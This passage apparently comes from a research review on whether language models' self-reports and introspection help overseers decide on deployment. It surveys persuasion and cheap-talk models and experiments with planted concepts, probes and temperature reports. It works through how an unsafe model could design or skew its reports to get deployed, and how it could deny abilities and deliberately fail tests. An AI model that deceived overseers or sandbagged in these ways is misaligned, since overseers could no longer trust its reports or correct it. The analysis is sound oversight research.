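Suppose the overseer in the deployment example asks the model whether the internal alarm H has fired. The model is honest but imperfect, and it says "alarm" with probability 0.8 when H has fired and 0.1 when it hasn't. Once we know whether H fired, the model's answer doesn't depend on the output warning O or on whether the model is unsafe. As before, the prior probability of "unsafe" is 20% and deploying an unsafe model loses 3.

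| O | Model's answer | With unsafe | With safe | Belief in "unsafe" | Payoff from deploying | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears | Either | 0.090 | 0.040 | 69% | −0.230 | Block |
| Absent | "Alarm" | 0.074 | 0.104 | 42% | −0.118 | Block |
| Absent | "No alarm" | 0.036 | 0.656 | 5% | +0.548 | Deploy |

The report makes no difference when O appears, because H must then have fired. When O is absent, an overseer without the report would always deploy. With it, the overseer can identify a group of models that are better to block. O and the report together are worth 0.548, about halfway between the 0.43 from O alone and the 0.66 from H.

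The report on its own would be worth 0.502, more than O, but neither is a garbling of the other. If the loss from deploying an unsafe model were only 0.6, the overseer would deploy whatever the model reported, and the report would be worth 0.68, the same as no signal. O would be worth more, at 0.694, because a warning from O is stronger evidence than an "alarm" from the model.

If the model always says "no alarm", its answer has the same probability in every state and the value falls back to 0.43. An overseer may not know whether the model is honest. If it is honest with probability *q*, independently of its safety, and otherwise always says "no alarm", O and the report together are worth 0.43 + 0.118*q*. When *q* is 0.5, that is 0.489, so asking the model is still worthwhile with these payoffs.

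Suppose instead that safe models answer honestly and unsafe ones always say "no alarm". An overseer who believes the answers blocks the safe models that report an alarm and deploys every unsafe model whose outputs show no warning. This earns 0.326, less than the 0.43 from ignoring the report. An overseer who knew how the models answer would deploy any model that said "alarm", even after a warning from O, because only safe models say it. That would earn 0.462. The report is therefore still informative, but to use it the overseer has to know how the models decide what to say.

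### When the model chooses what to say

If a model chooses its answers to influence the overseer, the table of probabilities for its report depends on its goals and on its prediction of the overseer's reaction. Economists have two main theories of this situation, which differ in whether they assume that the sender (here, the model) can commit to a reporting rule in advance.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses a signal but can't distort or conceal its result. The receiver sees which signal the sender chose. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both start with a 30% probability of guilt. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate but must report the full outcome. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every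 guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. When the investigation points to guilt, the probability of guilt is one half, just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

The judge is right 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone without an investigation.

The same thing can happen to an overseer. Suppose deploying an unsafe model loses 9, so the overseer deploys only if the probability of "unsafe" is at most 10%, and blocks the model if there is no signal. A model that knows whether it is safe, and gains from deployment either way, could commit to reporting "safe" whenever it is safe and 44% of the time when it is not. After a report of "safe", the overseer's probability of "unsafe" is exactly 10%. If the overseer deploys when indifferent, it deploys 89% of models, and its average payoff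 is 0, the same as if it blocked them all.

This report is still strictly more informative than no report, because the answer "unsafe" proves that the model is unsafe. An overseer with a loss of 3 would earn 0.53 with the report and 0.20 without it. The sender designed the report to just meet the threshold of an overseer with a loss of 9, who therefore gains nothing from it. An overseer with a larger loss also gains nothing, because they block the model after either answer.

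A sender who can't commit has less influence. Economists call this "cheap talk", because the sender can say anything without a direct penalty. Suppose a model prefers deployment whether or not it is safe. If saying "safe" made deployment more likely, safe and unsafe models alike would say it, and the overseer would learn nothing from the report. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state must be indifferent among all the messages it ever sends. In the deployment problem, every message must then lead to deployment equally often, so the report can't improve the overseer's decision. The notes also state that when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as meaningless messages would.

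Partly shared interests allow some communication. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, under standard assumptions, the sender divides the range of possible observations into intervals and in effect reports only which interval its observation falls in. Suppose a model's ability is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the overseer wants safeguards whose strictness matches it. The model wants safeguards that are 0.1 less strict. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. If the overseer believed exact reports, the model would understate its ability by 0.1.

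In the most informative equilibrium, the model reports only whether its ability is above or below 0.7. The overseer then sets the safeguards to 0.85 or 0.35, the midpoints of the two intervals. For a model with an ability of exactly 0.7, the payoff is highest at 0.6, halfway between those settings, so models on either side of 0.7 do better by reporting their side truthfully. The overseer's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without a report. If the model's payoff were highest with safeguards 0.25 or more below its ability, its report could give the overseer no information.

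Neither theory quite fits a language model. Its weights stay fixed between conversations, so it follows a fixed reporting rule, as a committed sender does. But the overseer can't see that rule, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the receiver can. The overseer can estimate the rule by questioning models whose internal alarm they have already read, but the estimate may not hold when more depends on the answer. A developer can also produce the results of cheap talk, even if the model isn't scheming, by retraining it until its answers get it through review. This process favours answers that lead to deployment, whether or not they are true.

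### Which claims a test can refute

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one extreme of communication. At the other extreme, the sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify what it says. A model's reports about its abilities can fall at either extreme. If a model says it can do something, we can ask it to show us, but if it says it can't, the claim is much harder to check.

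Mahran proves a version of this in *What Lies Beyond Perception* for claims about which inputs a model can tell apart. In the earlier example, the four worked solutions have valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. If the reasoning reader claims that it distinguishes the two answers, which it doesn't, an evaluator can refute the claim with the echo test. The reader will fail at least once when sent a solution with each answer. But if the full reader claims that it can't judge reasoning, it can treat every input exactly as the answer reader would. The claim would be true of the answer reader, so no test of behaviour can show that the full reader's claim is false.

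Mahran concludes that strategic self-reports add nothing to testing. They can't add proof, but a claim nobody can refute may still be evidence. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous ability, and a fifth of those deny it and deliberately fail every test. The rest admit to it, and the models without the ability truthfully deny having it. A denial then lowers the probability of the ability from 50% to 17%. Failing the tests would lower it by the same amount, so an evaluator who has run them learns nothing more from the denial. An evaluator who hasn't run them can get the same information from the denial without testing. But the 17% depends on knowing how many of the able models lie, and an evaluator can't find that out from behaviour alone if the liars imitate weaker models perfectly.

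Honesty has a limit of its own. A model computes its report from what it takes in, so if two inputs look the same to it, its reports on them are the same as well. The answer reader can't warn anyone that a particular solution is flawed, however honest it is. In the same way, an honest coding agent that doesn't distinguish cheating from a legitimate shortcut can't confess to cheating. Mahran points out that a model can learn of such a blind spot only from someone who does see the difference. (The result applies to inputs that the model sees separately. A prompt that contains both solutions is a third input, and the model may react to it differently.)

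### What counts as introspection

So far, we have judged a report by whether it improves decisions. Many researchers also want to know whether a model has introspected, meaning that it has found out about its own internal states instead of repeating what people say about theirs. They disagree about what this requires, and some of the proposed requirements are easier than others to express as comparisons of signals.

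In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the least demanding definition of introspection. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They reject one model's claim that it read a poem aloud several times while writing it, since the model was most likely imitating human writers. They accept some reports about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. In one example, a model on a low setting was asked to write a sentence about elephants and judge its own temperature from the result. It wrote a plain fact about their size and correctly answered "low".

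The temperature is the state of interest, and the report is an informative signal because its probabilities depend on the temperature. But the setting takes effect only after the network has calculated how likely each token should be, so the network's only evidence about it is the tokens already chosen, which an outsider can also read. The report therefore meets the causal definition but is a garbling of the text. Suppose high and low settings are equally common, the text looks wild 80% of the time at a high setting and 20% at a low one, and the model misclassifies its own text 10% of the time. The model's report is then right 74% of the time, while an outsider who classifies the text correctly is right 80% of the time.

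A table of probabilities cannot express the causal requirement. An app might have a "creative mode" that raises the temperature and also instructs the model to describe its temperature as high. The model's reports would be accurate, and useful to anyone who couldn't see which mode was on, but the temperature would not have caused them.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the causal definition is too weak. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and the person reads it and correctly says they have a fever, the definition counts this as introspection, although anyone else could have read the thermometer. They instead require the AI to learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no inside knowledge could by any method that takes the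 same amount of computation or less. This defines privileged access, and it concerns what overseers would gain from introspection, since a report that an outsider could match adds nothing to external evaluation.

In terms of signals, let *c* be the amount of computation needed to produce the report. The report has to be more reliable than every signal about the internal state that an outsider could compute with *c* or less. We have to exclude signals that use the report, because otherwise an outsider could always match the report's reliability by asking the model the same question.

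Blackwell's order ignores how much computation it takes to obtain a signal. Someone with the weights, the input and the random seed can recompute every internal state, so under that order no self-report can be more informative than what they already have. A self-report can have privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense only because the outsider's computation is limited, which makes their definition closer to usable information than to Blackwell's criterion. "More reliable" also has to be defined relative to a decision. If the model's report never raises a false alarm but misses some real cases, and the outsider's best signal catches every real case but raises some false alarms, neither is better for every decision. Whether the model counts as introspecting then depends on which kind of error we weigh more heavily.

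In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) defines a model as having privileged access if it explains itself more faithfully than another model can, given the same resources for training and running and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. This is easier to test than a definition that requires comparison with every possible process, but a better second model might still explain the first as faithfully as it explains itself. Li's definition excludes a model that answers by simulating its own behaviour and observing the result, since the second model could run the same simulation.

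Whether a model has privileged access to its own states can depend on which outside observer it is compared with. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the example of a model that reports how heavily it weighs different features when making choices. The model has privileged access relative to an observer who sees a single conversation, but perhaps not relative to one who can sample many of its choices and estimate the weights from them.

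### The same report from two mechanisms

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection. A language model uses its internal states in every computation, including when it classifies a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. Singh and colleagues therefore require "second-order" computation, in which the model represents something about its other representations, such as that they are abnormal or that its answer was a guess. Similarly, they argue, all computer programs use values in memory, but only some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

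Suppose researchers tamper with a model's internal states and ask the model whether it noticed. Tampering often makes activations unusually large. A rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever activations exceed a threshold could then give the correct answer without representing the tampering. The next table compares this rule with a mechanism that responds to the tampering itself.

| Situation | Size detector | Tampering monitor |
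|---|---|---|
| No tampering, ordinary size | Silent | Silent |
| No tampering, unusually large | Reports tampering | Silent |
| Tampering, ordinary size | Silent | Reports tampering |
| Tampering, unusually large | Reports tampering | Reports tampering |

If an experiment includes only the situations in the first and last rows, the two mechanisms give identical reports, so each is a garbling of the other and they have the same value in every decision problem. An experimenter can separate them by adding the middle rows, which distinguishes more states. Singh and colleagues recommend tests of this kind but don't regard success as proof, because a first-order mechanism might detect some other trace of the tampering. They would also look for evidence inside the model, such as later computations that use the signal as information about the model's own processing, for example to express more doubt.

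An overseer who is sure to meet only the situations in the experiment does not need to know which mechanism produced the report. But if the model may also produce large numbers for innocent reasons, the size detector will raise false alarms that did not appear in the experiment. For oversight, the requirement of second-order computation is most useful for choosing which further situations to test.

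A last requirement, which has no counterpart in a comparison of signals, is that someone who introspects can't be wrong about whose mental state it is, even if they are wrong about many other things. Zakharova draws on this philosophical idea in *Missing the Subject*. If you feel a pain, you can't be mistaking someone else's pain for your own. A language model that infers its temperature from a piece of text can make this mistake, because the text could have come from another system. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge the related difficulty that any model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as if it had taken part from the start.

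We can express part of the problem by including both models' temperatures in the state of interest. An experimenter could then give one model the other's text and see whose temperature its report follows. Even if the report always followed the right one, that would not show that the model represents the temperature as its own. A thermometer under a patient's tongue also tracks the right person's temperature. Zakharova goes further, arguing that current models have no persistent subject for such states to belong to. An overseer can decide whether to deploy a model without settling that question, because two reports with the same probabilities in every state support the same decisions, whether or not a subject makes them.

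## Do current language models report more about themselves than outsiders can infer?

To test whether a model's self-report adds anything, researchers need a checkable fact about the model and an outsider to infer it without asking the model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used the model's own behaviour as the fact and a second language model as the outsider.

### Predictions of a model's own behaviour

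Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own replies to a prompt, for example whether the reply would be an even number or what its second letter would be. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then ran the prompt to check. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompts.

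Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%, so the advantage in self-prediction didn't come from one model being better at prediction in general. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

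The model's predictions about itself also changed when its behaviour did. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by retraining it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, whereas a memorised self-description would still have described the old behaviour.

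These predictions gave an observer information that a rival model with 30,000 examples had failed to work out. But an observer who can send the prompt to the model doesn't need them, because the reply answers the question. Binder and colleagues accept that their tasks therefore have no practical applications. Self-prediction would be more valuable for situations that an overseer can't stage, but its advantage over prediction by another model disappeared on questions closer to oversight. When both models predicted whether Llama would abandon an answer if the user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable.

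Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its reply without writing it out and then reads the property from that reply, which it can't do if the reply is too long. The maximum length may have increased since 2024, because UK AISI has found that recent models can solve much longer problems without written working.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection. A model may predict itself better than another model can, without introspecting, because the two learned from different data. For example, GPT-4o may tend to guess that Llama would reply as GPT-4o does. If so, a close relative of Llama might predict Llama nearly as well as Llama predicts itself, and an overseer could ask the relative instead.

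### Settings and preferences

Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their temperature setting. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting.

Song and colleagues then compared these self-reports with the judgements of other models that saw only the instruction and the sentence. The self-reports were no more accurate than the other models' judgements, and neither beat chance. A report with the same probabilities at high and low temperatures is useless in any decision problem. Temperature is an unfavourable test, though, because the setting takes effect only after the network finishes its calculations.

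In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about a fact that does depend on its weights. They invented 100 characters with random preferences, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat who cares a lot about low ceilings. They trained the model on 50 choices by each character, without stating the preferences. In separate conversations, they asked it to choose as Macbeth and to say how heavily it weighed each of five attributes.

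The reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights that the model's choices revealed, so they accounted for about 29% of the variation. The outsider, a copy of GPT-4o without this training, could rely only on common sense about what people want, and its answers correlated at 0.10. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74, or about 55% of the variation.

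Plunkett and colleagues estimated the revealed weights by fitting a simple statistical model to 50 new choices per character. An outsider who had never seen the model choose would find its reports informative, but one who could collect the same choices would have those estimates and wouldn't need the reports. Asking is faster for the overseer, since it took ten questions per character instead of 50 choices.

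The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had trained into the model, from 0.46 to 0.71. These reports are more useful to an overseer, who wants to know about dispositions that a developer didn't intend. But these preferences are easier to guess from common sense, so it is less clear how much an outsider could have inferred. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the model introspects at all, because training it to have a preference might also train it to describe that preference.

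### Planted concepts

A sharper test uses a state that nobody could infer from the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted such states in Anthropic's Claude models. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly.

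Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so an outsider who read only the prompt could only guess whether there had been one.

This report resembles the specific test from earlier sections. A "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, although 100 clean trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the model had said "no" in all the unsuccessful trials, a "no" would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

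An overseer also has to know what to ask. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining concept injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

Lindsey also tested whether models use such information without being asked about it directly. He wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states, which shows that the model can draw on those states and that someone who tampers with them can mislead it.

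### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama reported an injection in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

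The wrong answers had little to do with what the researchers had planted. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Like the activation verbalizers in an earlier section, the models guessed something plausible when they couldn't identify what was there.

If the guess doesn't depend on the planted concept, the model's answer is a garbling of whether anyone planted anything. It doesn't distinguish between the 821 possible injections and only indicates that something is odd. That is enough for an overseer to decide whether to shut down a compromised model, but not to tell whether the thought was about sabotage or fruit.

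The correct names may not come from introspection either. Lindsey kept adding the pattern while the model wrote its reply, which pushes a model to talk about the concept whether or not it introspects. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in a middle or late layer. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. An outsider who read a long enough reply could identify a concept that surfaced this way.

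Some of the "yes" answers may also reflect a general willingness to agree. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at a layer and injection strength where this problem was small, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of replies, and said in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of real detection.

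This matters more for whether Qwen introspects than for the value of its answers. If an untouched model always denies having hands, then a model saying it has them is also evidence of tampering.

Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations untouched but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these cases as injections, a confusion that could matter more to an overseer. When given "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

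The models' answers therefore separate ordinary situations from odd ones, while the overseer wanted to separate tampering from everything else. This is less of a problem for an overseer who can read the prompt, because they can disregard the report when the prompt is obviously strange. The report is still useful when the prompt looks ordinary, unless the overseer has missed something odd in the prompt.

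### Answers already in the prompt

Other researchers have asked models to predict measurements of their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, sorted sentences into two groups by how the model's activations scored along some direction, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Models did better than chance, which looks like access to their own activations.

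Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only the numbers representing the input words before the network processed them. The classifiers matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers chose a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

They found the same in a study of conflicting beliefs. A prompt might contradict what the model has learned by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model then predicts which of three classes describes how strongly its activations favour each city. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% to 57% on the two measures for Gemma 3 27B, while the model itself scored 42% to 48%.

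An ideal reader with the prompt and the weights would never need such reports. Singh and colleagues' result is stronger because their classifiers were far from ideal, so the reports didn't even save an outsider any difficult computation.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control to test whether models can change their internal states on purpose. The researchers told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score. The score came from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment, but neither the instructions nor the sentence revealed this. The model saw its new score after each repetition, for 50 rounds.

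The four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, showed no reliable control. In the main example, the probe's reading drifted upwards whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied with the model and dataset.

This is mildly reassuring for an overseer who relies on a probe, since a model that could steer its activations by trial and error could change the probe's error rates. It is less reassuring if the model has information about what the probe detects. In a separate test, Lindsey asked Claude models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence, and their activations moved towards the pattern for that word.

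### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may also contain the information and fail to report it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether anything in their computation had changed. Ferrara paired each altered run with an unaltered one. Over 11,216 such pairs from the two models studied most closely, the answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A statistical test put any advantage over chance below 0.0015.

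A linear probe on the same activations could tell the two kinds of run apart, and in the layers closer to the output it made no errors on the runs Ferrara held back for testing. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, made a similar comparison with OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They added a strong disturbance to one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The table shows percentages correct, except that the first two figures for the model's own answer are AUROCs multiplied by 100.

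| Model and question | Probe | Model's own answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: did anything change? (Ferrara) | 95.8 | 50.1 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B: did anything change? (Ferrara) | 75.0 | 50.1 | 50 |
| OLMo 3 32B early in training: which sentence? (Rubin and colleagues) | 98.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B base model: which sentence? (Rubin and colleagues) | 99.1 | 89.6 | 11.1 |

In the first three rows, the internal states have a strict advantage over the model's answer, and a simple reader can use it. Suppose altered models were the unsafe ones in the deployment problem with a loss of 3. If the probe for Qwen made both kinds of error equally often, it would be worth 0.74, compared with 0.20 for either the model's answer or no signal. However, only the probe had the benefit of labelled examples.

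A model can learn from labelled examples to report whether a run has been altered. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen on 400 alterations, and it then correctly classified all of 100 new altered runs and 100 unaltered ones. The original Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after an alteration (AUROC 0.647), a difference that an overseer would miss by recording only the answers.

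The OLMo results suggest that a disturbance leaves a trace in the network before the model develops the ability to report it. A probe could find the disturbed sentence 37% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, because the architecture itself carries such disturbances forward. Rubin and colleagues therefore caution that a model that reports the right sentence may be reading an easy signal and may have no wider access to its own computation. The ability is also fragile, since the trained model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they introduced the disturbance six layers later.

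Whether a model reports an internal state can depend as much on the prompt as on the state itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B during the first part of a conversation and removed them before asking about them. By default, the model said "yes" with a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

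If the altered models are again the unsafe ones in the deployment problem, the default answer would be worth 0.20, the same as no signal. With the document, the answer would be worth 0.43, the same as the output warning O. An overseer who had tested only the default question would have concluded that the model couldn't tell whether it had been altered.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues traced the signal through the layers with the logit lens. The difference between runs with and without the injection was largest a few layers before the end, and the last two or three layers suppressed much of it.

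With the best of 24 prompts, the same technique recovered up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which of nine concepts the researchers had planted. Those 1.66 bits come from layer 62 of 64, so they measure what someone with white-box access could read, and the model's answer carries less information. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that models detect a disturbance without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald also object that planting a concept may make it a more likely answer whether or not the model recognises it.

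### Which internal states a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why some internal states reach a model's answers and others don't. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction in the activations that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. They call combinations of a few such directions the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

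To test whether reports depend on the J-space, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another sport. They divided each pattern into a part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, its effect disappeared.

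Both the part of the pattern inside the J-space and the part outside it differ from one concept to the next, so an ideal reader who knew the patterns could identify the concept from either part. The J-space's small share of the variance therefore doesn't imply a small share of the information. The rest of the network can use only some of this information, and what it can put into words depends mainly on the part of the pattern in the J-space.

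The model in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments also identified planted concepts more accurately than those in Lederman and Mahowald's. Gurnee and colleagues planted J-space directions only in the user's message, and the model named the planted concept in most trials. The word didn't appear elsewhere in its reply, as it might have if the injection had merely made the model more likely to produce it. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". The earlier failures to identify concepts may therefore depend partly on where and how the researchers planted them.

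Some states influence what a model does without entering the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in the past tense, it chose suitable words, but "past" didn't appear in the J-space readings unless the researchers had first asked when the events took place. A model can evidently use a fact without holding it in a form it can readily report. If the same is true of motives, an honest model might give an incomplete account of why it acted, and the overseer would need a probe or a record of its behaviour to learn the rest.

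### How far the results extend to newer and larger models

The weakest results come mostly from small models. The eight models Ferrara tested had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, and Ferrara leaves the question open for larger ones. Ferrara's alterations also didn't correspond to any recognisable concept. Lindsey found that even Opus 4.1 detected random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, at four times the strength used for concepts, so a model might miss Ferrara's alterations and still detect a planted concept.

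The positive results also come from older models. Binder et al. and Plunkett et al. worked with GPT-4o and models of its generation, and Lindsey's best results come from models older than Sonnet 4.5. None of these experiments included Claude Mythos 5, the model that asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states.

A model's capability doesn't reliably predict how well it reports on itself. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, but capability and performance were only weakly related among the other Claude models. The explanatory document that helped Qwen 32B lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

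Later training may also change the error rates of a model's self-reports, as it can for an activation oracle. In Lindsey's experiment, models trained only to predict text reported injections about as often when there was none as when there was one. Versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals sometimes had many more false alarms than the released versions built on the same base model.

The most promising result here for an overseer is that training models to report accurately worked for predictions, preferences and alterations. The researchers knew the right answers because they had run the prompt, chosen the preferences or made the alteration themselves. To train a model to report whether it would behave differently if nobody were watching, they would first need another way to find out the answer.
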